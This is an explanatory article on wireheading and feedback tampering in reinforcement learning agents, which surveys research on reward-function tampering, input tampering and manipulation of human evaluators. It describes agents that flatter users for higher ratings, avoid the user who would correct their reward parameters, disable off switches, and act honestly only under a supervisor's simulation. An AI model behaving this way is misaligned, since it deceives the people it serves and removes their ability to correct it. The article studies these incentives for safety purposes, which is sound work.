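# Feedback tampering and the hard problem of wireheading through the human evaluator

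## Two ways an agent can corrupt its own feedback

In feedback tampering, an artificial agent gains reward without doing its task by influencing the feedback that people use to train or update its reward function. It is studied as a form of wireheading, which in an AI system means corrupting the machinery that produces the reward. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) trace the word to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rodents' brains to stimulate "reward" directly.

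In 2017 Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divided wireheading into an easy and a hard problem, in a write-up of a conversation with his colleague Scott Garrabrant. The easy problem is to stop an agent from gaining by altering its own reward or utility computation. The hard problem is to make an agent serve a person's judgement without giving it a reason to manipulate that person. A known design solves the easy problem, at least on paper, but nobody has a general solution to the hard one.

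### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the highest score. Everything outside the agent is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current condition, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a home cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A standard RL agent is one that chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects to observe.

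The reward an agent observes comes from the implemented reward function, the scoring rule actually running at that moment. This rule can differ from the intended reward function, which matches what the user wants done. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, places the reward computation outside the agent because that computation defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily.

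This boundary is a convention. It works well for a chess program whose moves affect only the board, but it does not put the reward computation physically out of the agent's reach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that even a board game's score has to be stored in some sensor or set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. The paper describes this possibility as especially worrying when a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

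A simulation by Majha and colleagues shows the simple version. Their agent moved around a grid looking for tiles that gave reward. One extra tile replaced the reward signal with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, roughly ten quadrillion. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use this tile, while agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. Language models have done something comparable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function in fewer than one percent of trials.

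### The easy problem: an agent and its reward box

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a very capable agent that receives reward each time its programmers press a button, which they do whenever they like its behavior. Such an agent will find that controlling the button yields more reward than working out what the programmers want. It may behave well until it can take control. The programmers could respond by building the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards according to what is happening in the world, and they could even have the box punish attempts to modify it. But the agent still maximizes the box's output, so it still ranks capturing the box highest among its plans if it can do so.

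The remedy changes how the agent uses the box, not the box itself. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His alternative, the observation-utility agent, predicts the futures its plans would lead to, scores each one using the box as it is now, and picks the plan with the highest score. It does not try to predict what the box will output in those futures. If a plan leads to a future where the agent has rewired the box and the mug is still on the floor, the plan scores badly because the current box scores that future by where the mug is.

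Let f be the future that a plan leads to, N the function in the box now, and L the function that will be in the box in that future. A standard RL agent picks the plan with the highest expected L(f), while an observation-utility agent picks the one with the highest expected N(f). Rewriting the box changes L but not N, so only the standard RL agent can gain from it.

An observation-utility agent has no motive to falsify the score its planner compares, unless its utility function N itself places value on such changes. The agent also runs on hardware, so a clever one could falsify the component that holds the score. But it does not rank plans by the number that component will later hold. It uses N to evaluate what happens in the world under each plan, including a plan to falsify the component. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that a standard RL agent works against each defence designers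 add, whereas switching to observation-utility makes the problem vanish. RL researchers have a closely related design called current-reward-function optimization.

Demski compared the two kinds of agent to the difference between using an expression and mentioning it. "Paris is on the Seine" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about the name. A standard RL agent maximizes "the function in the box", whatever function that happens to be. Similarly, someone whose job is to please "the tenant of flat 4" could evict the present tenant and let the flat to someone easier to please. An observation-utility agent maximizes one particular function, much as a friend of the present tenant cares about that particular person.

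### The hard problem: the evaluator is a person

Dewey's design needs a function that the agent can query about futures that have not happened. A programmer can come close to writing one for mugs in a sink, but for many other tasks the standard is somebody's judgement, such as whether a report is good. The person whose judgements supply the feedback is the evaluator (in some systems a model stands in for the person), and the evaluator is part of the world in which the agent acts. A programmer can't copy a person into the agent to judge thousands of imagined futures, but can write a function that refers to the person, such as "read the user's rating".

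Suppose an assistant writes reports for a user, who rates each one from 0 to 10. Honest work earns a 6. A weaker report that flatters the user earns a 9, although the same user would give it a 3 without the flattery. If the assistant can also overwrite its reward computation to always return 10, it hands in nothing and still receives a 10, even though the user gives it a 0.

| Plan | Reward a standard RL agent expects | Score under the current function, "read the user's rating" | What the user would say without flattery |
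|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattery | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Overwriting the reward computation | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The standard RL agent overwrites its reward computation. The observation-utility agent does not, because it evaluates that future with its current utility function, which returns 0 when the user's rating is 0. But it still flatters the user, because it expects a rating of 9 with flattery and 6 without. Its planner is working as Dewey intended. Flattery leaves the utility function unchanged and changes its input. The function defines the user's judgement only as "whatever rating the user gives", so the agent can satisfy that definition by influencing the user.

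Punishing flattery works only if the user detects it often enough. If the user detects it with probability p and then gives a 0, flattery earns 9 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 whenever p is below one third. The penalty therefore fails against a skilled flatterer, which is a problem if agents become more capable.

A better function would be "the rating the user would give without flattery", which ranks honest work first, 6 to 3. Nobody can observe that rating directly, so the agent has to estimate it. Dewey's agents can in principle do this by starting from human-specified assumptions about how evidence bears on the utility function and improving their estimate as they learn. Demski and Garrabrant see two difficulties. First, the agent must reliably identify "humans" in the world, and merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. Second, an agent that correctly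 locates value in people may still have a motive to change what they value. In their example, an agent could give people a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug, because users in that condition are easy to satisfy.

*Embedded Agency* places this problem under "robust delegation", the question of how a weaker party can hand its goals to a more capable one without that capability being turned against it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the missing piece as a stable pointer to value, a way to refer to what people value that does not encourage the agent to hack the thing being referred to. They add that the comparison with use and mention does not obviously show how to build one. One proposal, the approval-directed agent, uses the person's rating of each action as the box. The whole argument assumes that the agent chooses its plans by expected reward or rating, and some critics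 deny that training produces such agents.

### Reward hacking as the wider category

Flattering the evaluator to get a 9 is also an instance of reward hacking, which covers any behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject, whether or not the agent alters the reward process. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things under the tables. Such a robot would exploit a fault in the scoring rule without altering its sensors, its code or its owner.

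*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares the proxy reward function that the agent optimizes with the true reward function. The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. The user's rating in the example fails this test, because switching from honest work to flattery raises the proxy from 6 to 9 and lowers the true value from 6 to 3. The condition is extremely hard to meet. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions partly at random, then for any two reward functions that rank the policies differently, some change of policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, unless one of the functions is constant. Almost every practical scoring rule is therefore hackable in principle, but the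 definition alone is not enough to predict which hacks an agent will find.

It also does not separate an agent that exploits a bad rule from one that interferes with the rule. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) made that separation by dividing reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering, and it listed human feedback among the things an agent might tamper with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) likewise reserves "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself.

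Flattery can be feedback gaming or feedback tampering. Some users already rate compliments generously, and an agent that exploits this tendency without lastingly changing the user is gaming the feedback. If months of compliments make the user less critical, the agent has tampered with the feedback by changing the evaluator. A single rating of 9 looks the same in both cases. The difference matters for the remedy because more careful raters would help against gaming, but tampering makes the raters themselves less critical.

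Recent papers on language models draw the boundaries differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear, as a well-documented form of specification gaming in deployed models, and reserves the term "reward hacking" for what happens in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts sycophancy in a category for surface features that happen to correlate with reward, and has a separate category for models that manipulate their judge.

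### Instrumental goals and how to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues set two conditions for an agent to have an instrumental goal, such as influencing its evaluator: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward the agent observes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. If no move can bring about the resignation, that benefit does not affect how the program plays.

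A designer can check for such goals by inspecting a causal influence diagram, a graph in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first may causally influence the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer who cares about students' test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, which do not directly affect the test results.

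The main rule for reading the graph is that an agent can have a reason to influence an event only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that event to the reward. The lecturer therefore has no reason to influence illness, which the decision cannot affect, or the paper reviews, because changing them would not improve the results. Attendance is on such a path, so the lecturer may have a reason to influence it.

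A diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow stands only for possible influence, so attendance might make no difference to the results. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that no test based on the graph alone can be more precise than the path test. Wherever a path exists, some choice of numbers for the graph gives the agent an incentive, though the real numbers may not. The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and a designer who has the causal relationships wrong will get the wrong answer from it.

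On such a graph, the easy problem is the path *action → later reward function → reward*. An observation-utility agent takes its score from the present function, so this path no longer exists. That holds however capable the agent becomes, which is why the method is attractive. The assistant's graph has two paths, *report → quality of the work → rating* and *report → user's opinion → rating*, and Dewey's design removes neither. The numbers 6 and 9 show that the second path matters for this user. If the user were immune to compliments, the graph would look the same, but the assistant would have no incentive to flatter them.

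*Agent Incentives* describes a similar case, in which a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The path *posts → user's opinion → clicks* gives the system a possible reason to stir up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinion then no longer affect the reward, which removes the path. This works only if the model accurately predicts the original user's clicks, which might require training it on posts that users saw one at a time. For the assistant, the corresponding model would have to give the flattering report a 3. A model trained on the user's ordinary ratings would give it a 9, so the assistant would keep flattering even though the diagram no longer showed a path through the user's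 opinion.

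## An agent that can edit its own reward function

Everitt and colleagues used a gridworld called rocks and diamonds to study the easy problem of wireheading, where an agent can reach its own reward computation. A gridworld is a set of square tiles on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time, and it is simple enough for a person to work out by hand what an ideal agent would do. In rocks and diamonds, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. Some of the tiles form a goal area, where the user wants diamonds and no rocks.

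At each time step the agent receives

reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Two tiles on the board hold the reward parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, which set the worth of each object. When the agent steps onto one of these tiles, it toggles that parameter between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters to the right values if the agent goes there. The intended reward function has diamonds at +1 and rocks at −1. The implemented reward function starts with these values reversed, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

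A real robot has no such tiles, but the program that computes its reward runs on a computer in its surroundings. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. An agent could use such a bug to set its own score.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent that follows the starting parameters and fills the goal area with rocks is gaming a badly specified reward function, not tampering with it. A tampering agent changes the objective to fit the world instead of acting on the world to achieve the objective.

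Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the scoring rule. It can rewrite the rule directly, as when it steps on a parameter tile, or influence the feedback that updates the rule, as when a robot that learns from a button on its head presses the button by banging its head against a wall. In input tampering, the agent leaves the scoring rule unchanged but falsifies the rule's information about the world, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Input tampering calls for a different remedy, which is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations.

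The 2019 version of the paper, by Everitt and Hutter alone, had three categories, because it counted feedback tampering separately, and it used a separate board for each. On the board for reward function tampering, the parameters started at the right values and there was no user tile, so any change to them made them worse. The 2021 version treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, since both change which scoring rule applies. Its board is a harder test because it has a user who needs to change the rule, so a good agent has to leave the parameters alone while letting the user alter them.

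In an online discussion of the 2019 version, a co-author equated Demski's easy problem with reward function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering. The co-author also matched current-reward-function optimization to the observation-utility agent, and added that input tampering did not fit Demski's distinction. This mapping relies on the older, three-part division. In the 2021 terms, "reward function tampering" covers both the easy problem and much of the hard one, so readers have to check whether a result concerns an agent editing code or misleading a person.

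### What the standard agent does

Suppose the board has three rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all four. The table gives the reward per time step once the agent has finished arranging them.

| Plan | Reward the agent will observe | Score under the starting function | Score under the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the diamond parameter to +1 and gather everything | 4 | 2 | −2 |
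| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Let the user correct the parameters and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The standard RL agent steps on the diamond tile, which sets both parameters to +1, and then collects everything. It also has to stay off the user's tile, because the user would set the rock parameter back to −1.

Everitt and colleagues' Claim 1 is that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They write "may" because there are exceptions, such as an agent whose reward function already gives every state the highest possible reward, which would gain nothing by changing it.

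*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to agents that understand the world well. An agent that controls its reward can collect the maximum at every time step, even when it cannot find a way to satisfy a human request. Because it maximizes total future reward, it also benefits from preventing people from switching it off or reversing the tampering. The prospect of tampering later would therefore give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. It might do its assigned work in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. The argument concerns the best policy for a given objective, and a trained agent may fall well short of that policy. The standard agent on the board shows a simple version of the same behavior when it avoids the user.

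### Scoring the future with the present function

Let S_t be everything about the world at time t except the reward parameters, and let Θ_t be the parameters in force at that time. R(S_t; Θ_t) is the reward that those parameters assign to that state. At time k, a standard RL agent chooses its action to maximize the expected value of

R(S_k; Θ_k) + R(S_k+1; Θ_k+1) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

where m is the last time step. In sum notation, this is the sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_t). Current-reward-function optimization uses the sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. The states still run into the future, but the parameters stay fixed at those in force when the agent makes its choice.

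Like Dewey's observation-utility agent, the agent scores each plan's predicted outcome with its current reward function. It takes only the first action of the best plan, then plans again at the next time step with whatever parameters the function has by then. On the board, this agent scores plans as shown in the table's third column, where gathering everything with an edited parameter earns 2 and gathering only rocks earns 3.

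Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to run into the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003, cited by them in its 2007 version) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment and the present utility function. The program therefore uses its present utility function to judge any proposal to replace that function with one that always returns the maximum. Dewey's observation-utility agent (2011) applies the same principle without requiring proofs.

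Schmidhuber's example of a utility function is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine will receive. The proof requirement protects that formula from a bad rewrite, but it doesn't ensure that the formula was a good choice to begin with. The formula would still assign a higher value to any action that increased the incoming rewards.

### A goal that may change on the way

Even if the agent scores the future with its current parameters, Θ_k, the user may later change them, and the agent will then pursue a different goal. It may even undo its own work. If its parameters reward both rocks and diamonds at first and only diamonds later, it may carry rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make space for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI). It is as if a different agent, with its own reward function, chose the action at each time step.

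A designer can handle this in two ways. The 2019 version called the resulting agents TI-aware and TI-unaware.

A TI-aware agent takes the change into account when it plans. It works backwards from the last step to the present, finding the action it would choose at each step under each possible setting of the parameters. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, it predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will gather the diamond and leave the rocks. That future scores −1 under its present parameters, while detouring around the user and then gathering rocks scores 3, so the agent avoids the user and fills the goal area with rocks.

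Claim 2 states that a TI-aware agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function. In the causal influence diagram, the path runs from the present action to the later parameters, then to the later action, and then to a later state that the present parameters score. The agent cares about the later parameters because they will determine its later action, not because of the reward they give.

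A variant in the 2019 version shows that this behavior depends little on whether the reward function is good. Two characters chase the agent around the board: an expert who gives correct feedback and a fool who approves of everything. A TI-aware agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it flees only from the other, so an agent caught first by the fool then avoids the expert.

A TI-unaware agent plans as if it will always follow its current parameters, even if they change. It expects to end with three rocks in the goal area whether its route to the rocks crosses the user's tile or goes around it, so it takes the shorter route. If that route crosses the tile, the user corrects the parameters. At the next step, the agent replans with the corrected values and gathers the diamond, as the user intended.

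According to Claim 3, a TI-unaware agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The agent plans as if later reward parameters do not affect its later actions, so in its plan, changing them would not affect its score. "Unaware" describes how the agent plans, not necessarily what it knows. Its world model could include the user's correction, and it could still plan as if its goal would stay the same.

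The good outcome on the board depends partly on the map, however. A TI-unaware agent doesn't look for the user, and it would not repair the user's means of correcting it if they broke. It would also walk over a parameter tile that lay on its shortest path, accidentally reversing part of its goal. Everitt and Hutter describe a more serious case, in which an agent earns reward for each diamond produced and can start a manufacturing process that nobody can stop. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once they are made. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards every diamond, and production continues even if the user later corrects the agent.

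A designer can mix the two approaches by building an agent that plans for changes in one of its components and ignores changes in another. For example, the agent could protect its beliefs about the world from damage while remaining indifferent to changes in its reward function.

### Omohundro's argument for preserving a goal

Claim 2 restates an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if its future self still works towards it, so any sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to keep its goal unchanged. He concluded that this drive would stop agents from altering their goal systems.

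In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds only for some agents. Their agents can replace their own utility function at any step without penalty. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility function to 1 for everything that happens. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future.

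A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and each step counts for γ times the step before, editing the function to always return 1 yields a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. No way of playing chess can earn more, so editing is optimal. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its edited rewards.

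A realistic agent evaluates the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts what its later selves will do. It refuses the edit because a later self that gets full utility for any move would play worse chess. The central theorem shows that every modification such an agent makes leaves its behaviour optimal by the original function. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not self-modify, which left open whether the agent would choose it.

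An ignorant agent also uses its current reward function, but it plans as if no modification could affect its later choices. It is therefore indifferent to the command that edits the function and might use it by accident.

The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-aware one and the ignorant agent to the TI-unaware one, yet the two papers favour opposite designs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded in 2016 that self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent. But on the rocks-and-diamonds board, the TI-aware agent ends up with a pile of rocks and the TI-unaware agent with the diamond. The papers disagree because they assume different things about the starting function. The 2016 paper measures performance by the initial utility function, and so assumes that this function captures what people want. An agent that guards its starting function is reliable if the function is correct,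 but otherwise it resists correction.

The 2016 paper acknowledges this and adds that if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself into one that no longer learns. The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper preferred the TI-unaware agent for systems that learn their reward function from a user's feedback, because the TI-aware agent has a reason to stop the user from giving more feedback.

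### What Claim 3 assumes

Claim 3 depends on three assumptions about the reward function, and each can fail.

The reward function must be private, meaning that nothing else in the world responds to it. This condition fails when other parties can read the agent's code and base their treatment of the agent on it. The agent may then need to change its reward function to strike a good bargain. Suppose a gatekeeper admits only agents whose rock parameter is −1, and most of the rocks lie behind the gate. A TI-unaware agent that now values rocks would set the parameter to −1 to get in, expecting to go on gathering rocks, but after the change it would no longer want them.

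It must also be uninformative, meaning that the agent can learn nothing useful about the rest of the world from the parameters. Suppose one of two corridors is blocked, and the user, who can see which, sets the parameters differently in each case. The agent could then use the parameters to choose its route, so it has a reason to influence when and how the user sets them. It would do this to get information, which is often harmless, but the proof no longer rules out interference.

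Finally, the rewards must be state-based, meaning that the current function may score the rest of the world but not the parameters that will be in force later. A cautious designer could easily break this rule by adding a penalty for any future change to the reward function. The agent would then lose reward whenever the user corrected the function, so it would have a reason to prevent corrections. A penalty for walking on the parameter tiles avoids the problem because it depends only on the agent's position. Everitt and Hutter suggest this for their board but leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for more complicated worlds. A realistic agent needs no penalty, since the theorem of Everitt, Filan and colleagues covers utility functions that do not depend on modifications.

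### Whether ordinary learning algorithms plan for the change

The two agents on the board plan explicitly, but many RL systems learn by trial and error instead. Everitt and Hutter suggested in 2019 that, of two standard algorithms, SARSA might be naturally TI-aware and Q-learning naturally TI-unaware.

SARSA and Q-learning both estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, they adjust the estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of a next action. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the one with the highest estimate, even if the agent takes another. If something regularly interferes with the agent's next action, SARSA's estimates come to include the effect, but Q-learning's do not. Researchers call SARSA an on-policy method, because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning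 an off-policy method.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods is not the right dividing line. They studied cases where a supervisor, a constraint or physical damage replaces the agent's chosen action. SARSA then has two natural versions: Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, while Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, as if the action had not been replaced. Both are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

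The difference showed up in two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries many policies and keeps whichever earn the most reward. In the other gridworld, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two methods avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interference is easy to interrupt but, for the same reason, does not avoid damaging itself. The TI-unaware agent has both traits.

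A further experiment shows that full reward maximization can produce an agent that behaves honestly only in simulation. The supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act on the real task, and intervened if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward function. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to complete the simulated task honestly and exploit the flaw in the real one. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught them every time. These two algorithms earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt considered them arguably preferable because they made the flaw visible.

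These results concern modified actions and apply to modified reward functions only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a designer should ask which next action an algorithm's update uses, as well as whether the algorithm is on-policy. Ordinary Q-learning is still unsafe on the rocks-and-diamonds board because it trains on the rewards it observes. Once it has stepped on the diamond tile and collected the extra reward, it will learn to do so again. To behave like a TI-unaware agent, it would need to train on rewards assigned by the current reward function.

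### Where the method stops

Current-reward-function optimization needs a reward function that the agent can apply to states it has only imagined. A standard RL agent learns a state's reward by visiting it. As Demski and Garrabrant note, the feedback about a state then comes from the state itself, so a corrupted state can supply its own high score. When the reward function is a computer program, designers can often give the agent access to it, but the program's inputs must match how the agent represents the world. A program that expects camera images is of little use to an agent that imagines the future in some other form.

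Replacing the current reward function with a learned prediction of reward is unsafe. Many agents that plan with a model of the world also learn a model of their rewards, which looks very similar to using the current reward function. But if such an agent wanders over the parameter tiles a few times and receives higher rewards afterwards, an accurate reward model will predict more reward for stepping on those tiles, and the agent will start planning to do it. Better predictions of observed reward make the agent more likely to tamper.

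The function may also be wrong, and the method will still protect it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a practical version for agents that learn from experience and tested it on a variant of rocks and diamonds. Diamonds in the goal area earned +1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch changed the observed reward for rocks to +10. The agent first trained on a board without the switch, which gave it a reasonable model of the reward.

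After that, the method checked each new experience whose reward differed noticeably from the reward model's prediction. It trained two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and used the current reward model and value estimates to score how each copy would behave. If the copy trained with the experience scored lower, the method discarded the experience. An agent that learned from the +10 rewards would start pushing rocks, which the current model scores badly, so those experiences never entered its training data. Over ten runs, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

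Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which they froze the reward model after the first stage of training and then trained the agent on it. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It failed where the frozen model was inaccurate. In one task, the agent could take a shortcut across a punishment tile. The penalty applied only when a supervisor was present, but the designers wanted the agent to avoid the tile always. In nine of ten runs of this task, the agent with the frozen model did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until the predicted reward was far above anything achievable, while the agent's real performance collapsed.

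The full method avoided these failures, but it also relies on a model that ranks bad behaviour below good behaviour. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect bonus items over and over instead of following the course. If the reward model already rewards collecting bonuses, the check will let that behaviour through. In one gridworld, the check did not help an agent that had skipped the first stage of training.

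A reward function that is easy to query and exactly as its designer wrote it can still fail if it reads a human reaction, as "read the user's rating" does in the flattery example. Such a function can meet all three assumptions, because nobody else needs to respond to it, it need not reveal anything about the world, and the user's opinion is part of the state it is allowed to score. Claim 3 can therefore hold while the agent manipulates the user. For agents that learn their goal from a person, Everitt and colleagues propose two other designs, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, which limit how the agent's influence on that person can change the goal it expects to serve.

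Everitt, Filan and colleagues give a similar warning about their chess player. They prove that a realistic agent will not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. But the proof does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report a win after every game, which would score highly under its original utility function.

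## An agent that fakes what its reward function sees

The chess player that makes its program report a win is tampering with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues study input tampering on a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, where the agent's camera shows only the four tiles to its upper right. The implemented reward function receives the same picture and gives a reward of 1 for each diamond that appears in the goal area.

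When the agent steps on one special tile, a fake diamond appears in the picture and covers one of the four tiles in view. Another special tile adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in the picture wherever the agent goes, but trying to add a fifth removes them all. The board has one real diamond, so an agent that uses no fakes can earn a reward of at most 1 per time step. An agent that collects four fake diamonds and then visits the goal area can earn up to 4.

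According to Claim 6, a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs in this way. The agent tampers when it changes the relationship between the diamonds and the picture beyond the range the designer intended. Turning its head also changes the picture, but doesn't count as tampering.

Current-reward-function optimization does not remove the incentive to fake the picture. It holds the scoring rule fixed, but that rule counts the diamonds in the picture, so a picture with four fake diamonds still scores 4. To score the actual diamonds, the agent would need a function that takes the world as input instead of a picture, which is much harder to query.

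### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), described the problem in a general form. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d. The environment produces an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At first, d leaves every observation unchanged.

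Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use the box. A standard RL agent programs it to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and an agent that has explored enough can become more certain than that that the box exists.

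An agent whose goal depends on its observations writes itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations writes itself ones that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them.

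The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see when they use the box, so they blind themselves. The RL agent can overwrite the reward alone and leave the rest of its view intact. On Everitt and colleagues' board, the agent and the reward function share one picture, so each fake diamond covers a tile the agent may need to see, which weakens the incentive to tamper. With separate cameras, the agent could fake the reward function's picture without obscuring its own.

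### Scoring the whole history

One remedy is a history-based reward function, which receives every observation and action so far. Claim 7 states that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history, so the function can compare the agent's actions with the policy's and give reward only while they match. On the board, such a function rewards the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops.

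This function works because it specifies the moves that solve the task, but a designer who can write it could program those moves directly and skip the learning. A useful reward function would recognize a finished task however the agent completed it. On this board, a designer could make the function count visits to the fake-diamond tile and subtract the fakes, but that requires knowing in advance that the tile exists and what it does. In a less familiar environment, the agent may find ways of faking that nobody anticipated.

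A history-based reward function also cannot prevent its own replacement, because it no longer affects the agent's reward once another function is in use. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a method such as current-reward-function optimization.

### Scoring what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions. The agent's utility function then scores the state of the world inferred using that model.

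In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on–off variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it earns 1 at each step if it guesses r correctly. An agent with an unaltered view can guess well because r always equals the value s had one step earlier. The variables follow a fixed cycle, except that s has a 1 percent chance of taking the opposite value at each step, so old observations gradually become less useful. The agent can also overwrite its view of s and v with any values. Doing so would not change r, and the accuracy of the agent's guesses would gradually fall towards chance. The agent's model predicts this, so the agent does not overwrite its view.

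The result depends on that 1 percent because, as Hibbard points out, an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer needs to look at it and so has no reason to keep its view clear. The method also requires the designer to describe what is valuable before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in the model the agent ends up with. Hibbard supports the approach with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

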